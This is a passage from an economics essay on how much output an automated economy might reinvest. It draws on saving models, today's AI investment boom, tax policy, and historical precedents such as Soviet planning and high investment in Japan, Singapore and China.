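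Automation could reduce saving. Alex Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save out of their wages for retirement and old people spend what they own. If wage earners save 20 per cent of their income and owners save nothing, Kaldor's formula gives total saving of 12 per cent of national income when labour earns 60 per cent of it, and 1 per cent when labour earns 5 per cent. In one of Benzell's simulations, longer-lasting software raises national income by 7.8 per cent at first. Then wages and saving fall, the capital stock shrinks by 65 per cent, and income ends up 4.2 per cent below where it started. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off.

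Kaldor's direction seems more likely, because rich people have historically saved more of their income than poor people. Imas adds that each period in Benzell's model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments and pension funds plenty of time to respond.

### When automation can pay for itself

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman (October 2026) build on Kaldor's idea to ask when automation can proceed without workers' savings. They treat "artificial labour" as a separate source of income. It does the work of people, but investors can build and own it like any other machine.

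To keep automating, investors have to replace worn-out machines and artificial labour, and pay to extend automation to new tasks at some minimum pace. Edhan and Hellman define breakaway as the point where saving out of the income from capital and artificial labour covers this whole cost without drawing on wages.

Suppose output is 100, of which capital earns 40, artificial labour 5 and people 55, and continuing to automate costs 28 a year. With the same illustrative rates, owners save 27 and workers save 2.75, so automation can continue only with some of the workers' savings. Now suppose machines take over more tasks and do them worse than people did, so output falls to 95. Capital earns 38, artificial labour 17 and people 40. Owners now save 33, which covers the cost of 28 without the workers' savings, even though the economy has shrunk. Edhan and Hellman prove the general result that a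 shift of income towards owners can make up for a loss of output.

Breakaway may not last. In the simplest version of the model, extending automation by a given amount costs more as fewer human tasks remain. The same extension costs five times as much when machines do nine-tenths of tasks as when they do half. Owners have to save enough to keep up with this rising cost, unless the minimum pace slows towards the end.

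After breakaway, workers could not slow automation by refusing to invest in it. Edhan and Hellman also find that a far-sighted investor would start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings were still useful, because the wages that fund them may shrink. However, the model takes saving rates as given, so it shows what owners could finance if they saved a lot, but not whether they would.

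### Why persistent savers come to own most of the capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, Trammell and Patel (2025) give a reason to expect saving to rise over time even if no owner changes his habits. In a labour-limited economy, accumulating capital partly corrects the inequality it causes, because each machine earns less and wages rise as rich people add more machines. When machines can do all the work, returns no longer fall in this way, so people who save more than others keep pulling ahead.

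Suppose q = 0.5 and d = 0.1, so capital earns 40 per cent a year after depreciation. One group, the savers, starts with a tenth of the capital and reinvests 80 per cent of its income from it, so its wealth grows by 32 per cent a year. Everybody else reinvests 40 per cent, so their wealth grows by 16 per cent a year.

| Years | Savers' share of all capital | Growth rate of the economy | Investment share (s) |
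|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.18 | 55% |
| 14 | 50% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 27 | 90% | 0.30 | 81% |
| 42 | 99% | 0.32 | 84% |

The investment share climbs from 55 to 84 per cent without a law or a campaign, because the people who save most own a growing share of the economy. The climb is slow if people differ only a little in how much they reinvest. If everybody else reinvested 70 per cent, for example, the biggest savers would need about 55 years to own half the economy.

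Several things could speed this up. Trammell and Patel note that rich people often earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Ownership also starts out very unequal. The richest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of household-owned shares in public companies, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent.

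The savers can also be institutions. Family trusts can stop heirs from spending a fortune, and charitable foundations can last for centuries. American foundations generally have to pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow the growth of one that earned 40 per cent.

The argument assumes that high savers, or the trusts they set up, keep saving heavily for decades, and that no war, confiscation or heavy tax interrupts them. Few past fortunes have met these conditions, though Trammell and Patel think AI could make the world more stable and give people more control over the wealth they leave behind.

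### Private AI investment today

Private companies are already financing a large AI build-out without a wartime planner. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* puts investment in data centres, computers and software at more than $1 trillion a year, or about 3.5 per cent of American GDP. About three-quarters of that is software of all kinds, so the figure is only a rough guide to AI investment. In the central scenario of a Brookings paper, reported in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), spending on data centres, power systems and specialized computing equipment averages 3.63 per cent of GDP from 2025 to 2032. In 1944 the American government spent more than ten times that share on defence.

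Prices now do some of the allocating that the War Production Board did by order. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) reports that companies in parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Computer prices, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, investment in computers grew at a 37.4 per cent rate and housing investment shrank at a 3.3 per cent rate (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

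But consumer spending grew at a 3.8 per cent rate that quarter. The boom has instead taken resources from other kinds of investment and from abroad. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the build-out alone has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the investment is imported. He finds that the accompanying rise in share prices has roughly doubled the effect. Baker thinks those gains are the main reason consumption is growing. Owners who feel richer spend more, while a high investment share requires them to spend less. So the boom shows that markets can move builders and chips quickly, but it has not yet tested whether markets can hold consumption down.

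### Taxes, spending rules and voters

If private owners made these decisions, governments could still overrule them. Trammell and Patel recommend a steep, progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide, because they see no other way to stop wealth from concentrating. They accept that it would slow growth more than such a tax does today, since growth in an automated economy depends directly on saving.

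In the two-group example, the government would have to take half of the savers' income each year, or 20 per cent of their wealth, to slow the growth of their wealth from 0.32 to 0.16. If it gave the money to people who spent it, investment would fall sharply. If a public fund reinvested 80 per cent of the money and paid out the rest as dividends, total investment would be the same as without the tax.

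Other taxes would do less to discourage saving. A flat tax on consumption, returned in equal payments to everyone, falls equally on spending now and spending later, so it does not penalize people who wait, but it would not stop the most patient owners from pulling ahead. Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances, because people seem to care less about money for their heirs than about money they will spend themselves. About half of what people leave is money they did not live long enough to use.

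Governments could also set a minimum rate of spending, which would lower s directly because it amounts to a 100 per cent tax on saving above some limit. If owners had to spend at least 40 per cent of their income after wear, growth in the example could not exceed 0.24 a year. Some owners would get round the rule by counting things close to investment, such as research, as spending.

Any of the taxes on capital could drive investment abroad. Owners rarely move factories overseas, but they can build new ones there. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries who puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At a 5 per cent return, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade, and at 100 per cent, after a year. Today rich countries can also pressure tax havens because the havens' economies are small, but an automated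 haven might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Voters might want more consumption, whoever owned the machines. In the illustration of Kaldor's formula, transfers that brought workers' income back up to 60 per cent of the total would bring saving back down to 27 per cent. Guaranteeing workers a level of income would cost much less than guaranteeing them a share. Suppose output is 100 and the government tops up workers' income to 60 and keeps it there. With q = 0.8 and d = 0.1, output doubles in just under four years. Workers' income is then 30 per cent of output, and total saving has risen to about 44 per cent. With q = 0.5, doubling takes between nine and ten years. Voters who saw output double while their own income stayed flat might well ask for more.

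It is unclear whether voters would still have the power to insist. Binder's warning about states that no longer need their citizens applies, but Trammell and Patel doubt that democracy depends on people being necessary for production. They argue that people may also have power because they can do damage, and that societies could deliberately preserve shared power, as office workers exercise because their jobs no longer keep them fit. They think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would not have to reward hard work and many people regard inherited wealth as undeserved. This is plausible, although Dorr and Shin's finding about rich elites is evidence against it.

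### Who would buy the output?

If wages collapse, companies may have little reason to expand. Imas illustrates the worry with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Once machines do both jobs, the workers have no income and the owners can eat only so much, so the machines stand idle and output falls.

His simplest model makes output equal to what people spend. If A is the spending that does not depend on income, and m is the average fraction of extra income that people spend, then

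Y = A/(1 − m)

Workers spend 90 per cent of each extra dollar and owners 20 per cent. When labour earns 60 per cent of income, m is 0.62, and with A = 38 output is 100. When labour's share falls to 5 per cent, m drops to 0.235. Lower prices raise A to 40, but output still falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

This version has no investment. In a second version, investment is 15 per cent of output before automation and would have to exceed 50 per cent afterwards to keep output at 100. Imas considers that unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear. In his example, output falls to about 37.

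That share is very close to the 52.5 per cent in the earlier example of automated reinvestment. A machine maker that buys steel and robots creates demand just as a shopper does, so owners who reinvest half of all output make up for the workers' lost spending. They would have good reason to if machines earned 40 per cent a year after wear. In the Second World War the state was the buyer and took the risk, whereas in an automated economy each owner would have to trust that others would keep buying.

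The danger is probably greatest early in the transition. AI might take over a large share of office work before robots can build factories cheaply. Wages would then fall while good investments were still scarce, and companies might not build even if interest rates were cut. Later, owners who had everything they wanted could still stop investing, unless they cared about power, status or keeping up with rivals.

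Imas thinks advanced AI will probably not shrink the economy, because labour's share would have to fall very far and people have kept finding new things to want, from air conditioning to foreign travel. He also expects governments to act before output collapses. He still thinks weak demand could hold growth back, and he proposes a national investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, like Alaska's. Citizens could not sell their stakes, so nobody could lose them through a bad decision or a scam. The fund would support demand, but its dividends would also raise consumption, so its effect on s would depend on how much it paid out.

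### Could authoritarian states reinvest more?

A government that ignores voters could refuse to pay such dividends at all. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in industrial growth and win an industrial race after losing the race to AGI.

The growth equation shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose that voters in a democracy hold the investment share at 27 per cent while an autocrat imposes 57 per cent, with q = 0.5 and d = 0.1 in both countries. The democracy grows at 3.5 per cent a year and the autocracy at nearly 19 per cent. If the autocracy started at half the democracy's size, it would overtake in less than five years. It could waste half its investment and still grow slightly faster.

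A bloc may not need to reinvest a wartime share of output to move further ahead of its rival. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) models two competing blocs. The leading bloc uses the income from its lead to buy more hardware, which lets it use more AI, and wider use improves the technology. If this loop is stronger than the forces that help the other bloc catch up, even a small lead keeps growing. Sytsma considers AI infrastructure spending of up to 10 per cent of GDP a year and calls the top of that range a wartime-level mobilization, although the American defence share in 1944 was nearly four times as high. The model fixes saving rates in advance, so it cannot show which kind of government would reinvest more.

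The comparison between an autocrat and voters also leaves out private owners. If owners in a democracy saved 60 per cent of their income and voters let them, their country would grow about as fast as the autocrat's. Owners might also move new investment out of a country whose ruler could seize it. An autocrat also has other uses for output, such as weapons, palaces and rewards for supporters, none of which builds more machines.

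Past growth gives little support to the idea that authoritarian states generally grow faster. The Soviet Union did force high investment on its people for decades, and *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (Millemaci, 2025) lists China, Indonesia, Singapore and South Korea among the countries that grew fast under autocracy. But growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, with very bad results as well as very good ones. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu find in *The Personalist Penalty* that where autocracies grow more slowly, the shortfall is concentrated in regimes dominated by one person or a small elite. However, labour limited growth in all of these economies, so the record may understate what forced investment could do under full automation.

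Britain, with an elected parliament, devoted more than twice as large a share of its output to the Second World War as Mussolini's Italy did, so dictators do not always extract more than elected governments.

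## Peacetime economies that invested heavily for decades

The Soviet Union, Japan, Singapore and China invested a large share of their output for decades, mostly in peacetime. They are a closer precedent for a reinvestment drive than the wartime powers, because the output they held back from consumers went into steelworks, power stations, railways and housing, much of which helped to produce more later. The Soviet Union used the most force and was the only one of the four whose planners had an explicit theory of machines making machines.

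### The Soviet plan and Feldman's model

In 1928, when the first five-year plan began, most Soviet people still worked on farms. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) reports that investment rose from 8 per cent of national output that year to over 20 per cent by the mid-1930s. It was 22 per cent in 1950 and had reached 35 per cent by 1989. Planners also had the industries that made machinery and buildings keep more of their output for their own expansion, from about 7 per cent in the 1920s to 23 per cent by the mid-1930s. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) reports that between 1928 and 1940 output rose 4.5-fold for pig iron, 9-fold for electricity and 20-fold for machine tools.

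The theory came from Grigory Feldman, an electrical engineer at the state planning agency. Some party planners believed they could set the main goals by intuition and then check the supplies for each industry. According to *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, Feldman thought this hopeless because it did not show how faster growth in one industry would affect the rest.

The 1928 paper translated as *National Income and Its Growth* divides the economy into two parts. One keeps consumption at its present level, and the other makes the capital that lets the economy expand. Capital cannot easily move between them, because a rolling mill, for example, cannot weave cloth. How fast the economy can grow therefore depends on how much capital is already in machine-making and how much of their own output the machine makers keep.

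In a simplified version of the model, as in the American machine tool industry, machine-making capital grows at aq − d, where a is the fraction of their output that the machine makers keep, q is output per unit of capital, and d is the rate of wear. The course note *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019) compares different values of a for an economy with q = 0.25 in machine-making and no wear. Such an economy might start with 20 units of capital in machine-making and 80 in consumer industries, with q = 0.25 in both.

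| Years | Consumption if machine makers keep a fifth | Consumption if they keep four-fifths | Investment share if they keep four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| 5 | 128 | 111 | 38% |
| 10 | 165 | 140 | 57% |
| 15 | 212 | 219 | 70% |
| 20 | 272 | 435 | 76% |

An economy that puts more of its new machines into making machines consumes less for about 14 years than it otherwise would have, and makes up the accumulated difference after about 19. Its consumption never falls below the starting level, even though the investment share nearly quadruples, but this result assumes that capital does not wear out. If capital wore out at 5 per cent a year, the consumer industries would lose 4 units of it in the first year and receive only 1 from the machine makers, so consumption would fall.

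Feldman accepted making machines for their own sake only as a temporary measure, to allow consumption to grow faster later. In the second part of his paper, *The Interdependence of the Rates of Growth*, he also showed that machine-making capital cannot grow faster than its own productivity, even if the machine makers keep all their output. Binder's maximum growth rate is a far more detailed version of the same limit.

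Feldman's model did not include labour as a constraint. He assumed a labour surplus because the Soviet Union was short of capital rather than people, with millions of workers who had no equipment beyond gloves and shovels. He called a shortage of labour "a limiting condition, though a distant one", and the shortage arrived about forty years later.

### Collectivization and whether coercion paid

From 1929 the Soviet government forced peasants into collective farms, which had to hand over much of their produce at low prices. The state resold the food at higher prices and used the difference to pay for investment. It also deported large numbers of families it classed as kulaks, or rich peasants. Most estimates of deaths in the 1932–33 famine range from about five to nine million. Robert Allen calculates that the food available in 1932 was 2,022 calories per person a day, almost the same as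 in 1929, when there was no famine. He concludes that people starved because of how the government distributed the food.

In *Farm to Factory* (2003), Allen asks how much of this made the economy grow. He built a model of fifty equations and removed Soviet policies from it one at a time. He summarizes the results in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*. The starting point is a 1928 GDP of 200.9 billion roubles at 1937 prices.

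| Simulated economy | GDP in 1939, billion roubles |
|---|---|
| Firms hire only when it pays, machine makers keep 7% | 240.6 |
| The same, but machine makers keep 23% | 290.3 |
| Output targets and easy credit added | 348.3 |
| Collective farms added | 364.6 |
| Actual 1939 figure | 344.9 |

Putting more machinery back into machine-making raised output by 21 per cent. Giving factories output targets, and bank credit to meet them regardless of profit, added another 20 per cent, because factories hired people who would otherwise have had no work. Collective farms added only about 5 per cent, mostly by driving people from the land into the cities.

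Even that 5 per cent is doubtful, because the model's error is larger. With collective farms included, the model overestimates 1939 GDP by nearly 6 per cent. The simulation without collective farms also puts GDP slightly above the actual figure. It assumes that peasants still farmed for themselves and sold in markets, as they had under the New Economic Policy of the 1920s. Allen concludes that the Soviet Union could have industrialized almost as fast without collectivization, which he calls a human catastrophe.

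Cheremukhin and colleagues judge the whole programme more harshly. They treat the Soviet Union as a market economy with frictions, such as a gap between farm and factory earnings. They work out how large the frictions must have been from the actual figures for output, labour and capital, then substitute those of another economy to see what would have happened. The published version of their paper, *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, finds that Soviet industry grew mainly because planning broke the monopolies and barriers to entry that had held back industry under the tsars. Productivity in both farming and industry meanwhile did much worse. The paper finds no sign that growth came from a "big push", in which many interdependent industries expand together and make one another profitable.

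*New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich 2024), a survey of the field, reports that the gains and losses roughly cancel and that Soviet GDP in the 1930s looks much like a continuation of the tsarist trend. Consumption was lower than that trend implied because much more of GDP went to investment. (Sergei Guriev co-wrote both the survey and the study.) Other comparisons are less stable. A comparison with the policies of the 1920s depends on how fast productivity would have grown under them, which archival evidence cannot establish. If it had grown by 0.5 per cent a year, Stalin's economy would have caught up with that alternative by the end of the 1930s, but if it had grown by 2 per cent, as Japan's did, Stalin's economy would have fallen far behind.

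Although the two sides reach different conclusions, both find that most of the growth came from moving labour and capital from farms to factories, and neither finds much benefit in collectivization. According to the survey, farming employed 87 per cent of workers in 1928 but produced 48 per cent of GDP. If output per worker in each sector had stayed the same, moving a tenth of the workforce out of farming would have raised GDP by 34 per cent.

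Estimates of Soviet consumption also differ. Allen estimates that consumption per person rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s. He accepts that real wages fell in most city jobs, but attributes the rise in consumption to the millions who left poor villages for better-paid work. Earlier estimates showed consumption falling and not recovering until around 1950, and household surveys from the time suggest that people ate slightly less. Zhuravskaya and colleagues conclude that living standards grew modestly at most. On either view, consumption fell as a share of output, but it may not have fallen in absolute terms once the famine was over.

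### Why Soviet capital stopped paying

The investment share kept rising for half a century, but each extra rouble of capital produced less.

| Growth per year | 1928–40 | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Capital | 9.0% | 9.5% | 8.0% | 7.9% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Labour | 3.3% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

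Compounded, these rates imply that output per unit of capital (q in the growth equation) fell by about 70 per cent between 1950 and 1985. The true fall was probably smaller, because Soviet statisticians underestimated how fast capital goods prices were rising. Allen found that correcting for this made no important difference to his results.

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed an explanation in 1970. He described Soviet output with the formula

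Y = A[hK^(−p) + (1 − h)L^(−p)]^(−1/p)

where L is labour and A and h are constants. The number p determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 + p), which measures how easily capital can do the work of labour. If the elasticity is zero, every machine needs a fixed crew, and a machine without a crew is useless. If it is one, doubling the capital always raises output by the same percentage. Weitzman estimated p at about 1.48, which gives an elasticity of 0.4.

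The difference is small at first but becomes enormous. This table uses Weitzman's value of h, 0.639, and starts with capital and labour both equal to 1.

| Capital, with the same workforce | Output if elasticity is 0.4 | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.43 times | 1.56 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 1.91 times | 4.4 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 1.99 times | 19 times | 100 times |

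With an elasticity of 0.4, output can never quite double, however much capital the country builds. Allen put Weitzman's formula into a simple growth model with the actual Soviet investment rates. The model reproduced both the rapid growth and the slowdown, and its figure for GDP per person in 1989 was within 10 per cent of the real one.

In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, Easterly and Fischer (1995) supported Weitzman with later data. They found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for the country's investment and education levels. Capital also grew faster than output in Japan and South Korea, and at least as fast as in the Soviet Union, so that alone could not explain the poor Soviet growth. They argued that the Soviet Union differed in how poorly its capital substituted for labour.

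This result is less secure than its fame suggests. *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (Beare 2008) found a simple error in the statistical work and reported that correcting it changed the results substantially. *Reply to Brendan Beare* (Easterly and Fischer 2008) accepted the criticism but said that a modified version of the model still showed a low elasticity.

Other evidence also indicates that labour had run out. The share of first-shift factory jobs left unfilled rose from 1 per cent in 1960 to 12.2 per cent in 1985. In the 1970s a research director at the planning agency reported that 10 to 12 per cent of newly added capital stood unused because there was nobody to operate it.

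Allen agrees that the end of surplus labour was the turning point, but thinks the low elasticity is an illusion. In 1950 output per person was $2,834 in the Soviet Union and $1,873 in Japan. Both countries then raised investment to more than a third of output. By 1989 output per person was $7,078 in the Soviet Union and $17,757 in Japan, although Japan had nearly twice as much capital per person and should have run into diminishing returns first.

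His explanation is that Soviet leaders spent the money badly. From the 1960s they put it into re-equipping old factories instead of building new ones, and into Siberian mines and oilfields as older ones ran down. In iron and steel, where most investment went to existing plants, capital grew by 55 per cent between 1975 and 1985, while output grew by 10 per cent and employment by 9 per cent. Japan had built nine huge new steelworks on the coast. Soviet electricity generation spent a much larger share of its money on new plants, and its output rose by half while its capital rose by 70 per cent. The arms race made matters worse by taking engineers and researchers away from civilian industry.

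Allen's case seems to me the stronger one on steel, where so much new capital saved no labour, and the Japanese comparison is hard to explain by technology alone.

 

But the two explanations overlap. Old plants that stayed open kept their workers, so bad investment helped cause the labor shortage that left new machines idle.

### Japan, Singapore and China

The East Asian countries reached similar or higher investment shares without a Soviet-style planned economy, although the Chinese state kept a large role.

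| Country | Early share of output | Highest share | How long it stayed high | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 8% (1928) | 35% (1989) | above 20% for about four decades from 1950 | state plan, taxes on goods |
| Japan | 17% (1950) | 38% (1989) | above 30% for about three decades | household saving, bank loans, retained profits |
| Singapore | about 11% (1960) | about 47% (1984) | above 30% for about three decades | compulsory saving, budget surpluses, foreign firms |
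| China | about 30% (early 1970s) | about 47% (around 2011) | about 40% or more since 2004 | household saving, retained profits, state banks |

Japanese families saved more than a fifth of their disposable income in the mid-1970s. They put much of these savings into banks and the post office, which lent the money to industry and public works. Companies also reinvested a large part of their profits. Saving was voluntary, but the government encouraged it by keeping consumer credit scarce and giving savers tax breaks.

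Singapore compelled people to save through its Central Provident Fund, which takes contributions from workers and their employers, set as a percentage of wages, and holds them in an account in each worker's name. The combined rate rose from 10 per cent in 1955 to 50 per cent in 1984. The government cut the employers' contribution after a recession in 1985 because it made labour too expensive. Workers could use their accounts to buy flats, so they benefited from their savings long before they retired. Foreign companies built many of the factories, so local savers did not have to finance them.

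In China, households saved heavily, partly because pensions and health insurance were limited. State-owned companies kept most of their profits, and state banks paid depositors low interest and lent cheaply to companies and local governments. Investment was about 40 per cent of GDP in 2024, according to official figures, down from the peak but still about twice the share in many rich countries.

In China, too, household consumption rose while its share of GDP fell. The share fell from nearly half in 2000 to a little over a third in 2010, but output grew by about 10 per cent a year, so consumption roughly doubled.

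### Growth from added inputs

In 1995 the economist Alwyn Young calculated how much of East Asia's growth came simply from using more capital and labour. For Singapore between 1966 and 1990, he found that output grew by 8.7 per cent a year, capital by 11.5 per cent and labour, adjusted for better education, by 5.7 per cent. Giving capital a weight of 0.49 and labour 0.51, productivity growth was

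8.7 − 0.49 × 11.5 − 0.51 × 5.7 = about 0.2 per cent a year

Nearly all the growth therefore came from added inputs, and some of those increases could not be repeated. The share of Singapore's people who had jobs, for example, rose from 27 to 51 per cent and could not double again. Young found that productivity grew faster in Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, at around 2 per cent a year, but that this was not far outside the range seen in other countries.

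Chang-Tai Hsieh objected in 2002 that if Singapore had accumulated so much capital with so little gain in productivity, the return on capital should have fallen steeply. He measured what capital earned and found that the return had held steady, which implied productivity growth about 2 percentage points a year higher than Young's estimate. Either the national accounts overstated investment or Singapore kept finding better uses for capital. If the return did hold steady, a small country could invest more than 40 per cent of its output for years without exhausting its opportunities, at least while it could bring in foreign technology and sell to the whole world.

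Returns in China held up for a long time too. Chong-En Bai, Hsieh and Yingyi Qian estimated in 2006 that capital there had earned about 25 per cent a year in the 1980s and still earned about 20 per cent after 1998. Investment has since produced less growth. In the 2000s China invested around 40 per cent of GDP and grew by about 10 per cent a year, or 1 point of growth for every 4 points of investment. In 2024 it invested about the same share and grew by 5 per cent, so each point of growth took 8 points of investment.

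That is a rough measure, since growth depends on more than investment. The number of Chinese people of working age has been shrinking for more than a decade, and fewer are left on farms to move into factories. The country also has less foreign technology left to copy. But more workers would not have made it worthwhile for local governments to borrow to build roads and railways with little traffic, or for developers to put up flats that nobody bought.

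### How much of the limit automation would remove

Fast growth in an automated economy might not need a larger investment share than these countries managed. With q = 0.5, d = 0.1 and an investment share of 40 per cent, output grows 10 per cent a year and doubles in about seven years. With q = 0.8, it grows 22 per cent a year and doubles in just over three years. So the East Asian record is a better precedent than the war for a share of about 40 per cent held for decades. It doesn't support the much higher shares behind the fastest forecasts, because none of the four countries kept investment above half of output.

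The shares are also not quite comparable, because housing counts as investment and took a large part of the money in Singapore and China. For residents, some of this investment was close to consumption, and flats do not produce more machines. An automated economy that invested 40 per cent of its output in the same mixture would expand its industry more slowly than the growth equation implies.

Full automation would remove the most important cause of falling returns in these countries, which was that capital grew faster than the workforce. The idle Soviet machines would have had robots to run them, and Singapore would not have needed to double the share of its people at work. Waste is a different matter. If a fraction w of investment produces nothing useful, the growth equation becomes

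g = s(1 − w)q − d

With s = 0.4, q = 0.5 and d = 0.1, wasting a quarter of investment halves growth from 10 to 5 per cent a year, and wasting half of it stops growth. An automated economy could still build steelworks in the wrong place. Soviet planners made their worst mistakes when they could no longer raise output just by building more of everything. But if an economy doubled every few years and stopped repeating its early mistakes, they would soon be small relative to its size.

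People would also still want to consume in an automated economy. Japanese households saved less as the population aged and retired people drew on their savings, and by the mid-2010s their saving rate was close to zero. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but in their plan for 2026 to 2030 they still aim to raise household consumption noticeably as a share of GDP, partly because Chinese factories can already make more than domestic customers will buy.

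## Whether an automated economy could hold a high share for decades

No peacetime investor put more than half its output into capital, and even at its fastest China took about seven years to double its output. An economy that doubled every year or two could reach much higher investment shares without anyone consuming less than before.

Suppose output is 100 a year and people consume 80 of it, about the same proportion as today. The other 20 is investment. If output doubles while consumption stays at 80, investment is 120 out of 200, or 60 per cent. After a second doubling it is 320 out of 400, and after a third 720 out of 800. The investment share is then 90 per cent, higher than any wartime share, even though consumption has not fallen.

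The last column of this table shows what people could consume if the owners stopped expanding and only replaced worn-out machines, with q = 0.8 and d = 0.1 as before.

| Doublings | Output | Investment share if consumption stays at 80 | Possible consumption if expansion stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 87.5 |
| 1 | 200 | 60% | 175 |
| 2 | 400 | 80% | 350 |
| 3 | 800 | 90% | 700 |

A high share therefore need not lower living standards, but people forgo more consumption with each doubling. If expansion stopped at the start, they could consume about 9 per cent more. If it stopped after three doublings, they could consume nearly nine times as much. Governments in the 1940s had no such abundance to withhold, so they never had to defend austerity under those conditions.

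Consumption would more likely rise too, but more slowly than output. If output doubled every year and consumption grew by 10 per cent a year, people would consume a third more after three years, and the investment share would be about 87 per cent. Household consumption in China grew by less than 10 per cent a year in the 2000s. The investment share stops rising only when consumption grows as fast as output.

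### Changing what the economy makes

This arithmetic leaves out the time it takes to switch from consumer goods to capital goods. In Binder's model of this switch, a planner directs 71 American industries, starting from their actual output in 2017. At each moment the planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capital to give it. No industry can produce more than its machines and buildings allow. The planner must keep supplying everything people consume today and hold net exports constant. All other output goes towards reaching the mix of industries that can grow fastest.

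Economists justify this goal with the turnpike theorem, even though nobody wants machine tools for their own sake. A planner who wants as many houses as possible by some distant date does best by first building up the fastest-growing mix of industries and switching to houses late on. In the same way, a driver on a long journey can save time by going out of the way to reach a motorway.

Binder measures the economy's size by its energy production. If plants run around the clock, energy production doubles after 2.4 years, quadruples after 3.8 and reaches eight times its original level after 4.9. If plants run only as much as they do today, reaching the same levels takes 4.3, 6.2 and 7.7 years. These figures include the cost of robots and computing but assume new capital is useful at once. With average delays of about four to six months, the first doubling in the round-the-clock case takes the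 four years mentioned earlier.

In the round-the-clock case, the investment share passes 60 per cent by the second year and approaches 90 per cent by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would keep consumption flat for that long. When he lets consumption grow after the first year, the investment share is about 40 or 50 per cent in the early years, depending on how fast consumption grows, and climbs later.

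He also tries capping the investment share, with people consuming the rest. Consumption still cannot fall below today's level, so the actual share may start below the cap.

| Cap on investment share | First doubling, no delay | First doubling, half-year delay | First doubling, one-year delay | Second doubling, half-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 70% | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | about 5.6 years | 1.9 more years |
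| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 2.3 more years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years | 3.2 more years |

Raising the cap from 30 to 50 per cent brings the first doubling forward by about a year. Going from 50 to 70 per cent saves only two or three months, and raising the cap above about 70 per cent has no further effect, because the industries that make capital goods are already expanding as fast as they can. The share matters more for the second doubling, when those industries are larger.

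According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, construction, machinery, motor vehicles, electronics, primary metals and fabricated metals together make up about 10 per cent of American output. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, they would make up about 62 per cent at today's prices. Cutting consumption would do little to speed up this shift because, as in Feldman's model, capital cannot easily move from one industry to another.

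Some methods that helped in wartime would not help much here. Postponing purchases of durable goods makes almost no difference in the model, because durable goods account for less than 2 per cent of consumption. Scrapping or converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, because people are using most of that capital and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

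Binder also offers a simpler calculation, in which an automated sector reinvests everything it makes and the ordinary economy adds a fixed fraction of GDP each year. If the fraction is 13 per cent, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1 per cent, doubling still takes only about twelve years, because nearly all the growth comes from the automated sector's own output. At first, then, heavy reinvestment by the new sector matters more than heavy reinvestment by the whole country.

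The planner in these models makes no mistakes and doesn't have to persuade anyone, but real investors might hesitate for years or build the wrong things. However, the economy may already be largely automated before machines can do all the work, which would shorten the changeover. Some households' living standards could also fall, even if total consumption stayed the same. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and households whose incomes did not keep up would have to consume less.

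### The share a planner would choose

After the changeover, the growth equation is a better guide, and the question is how much people would want to invest. Economists often answer this by imagining a single planner who weighs everyone's consumption now against their consumption later. That approach leaves out who owns the machines, which is central to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*.

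The planner's preferences are described by two numbers. The first, r, measures impatience: the yearly rate at which consumption counts for less just because it comes later. The second, n, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If n is 1, doubling people's consumption halves the value of an extra unit to them. If n is 2, doubling cuts that value to a quarter, and if n is 4, to a sixteenth.

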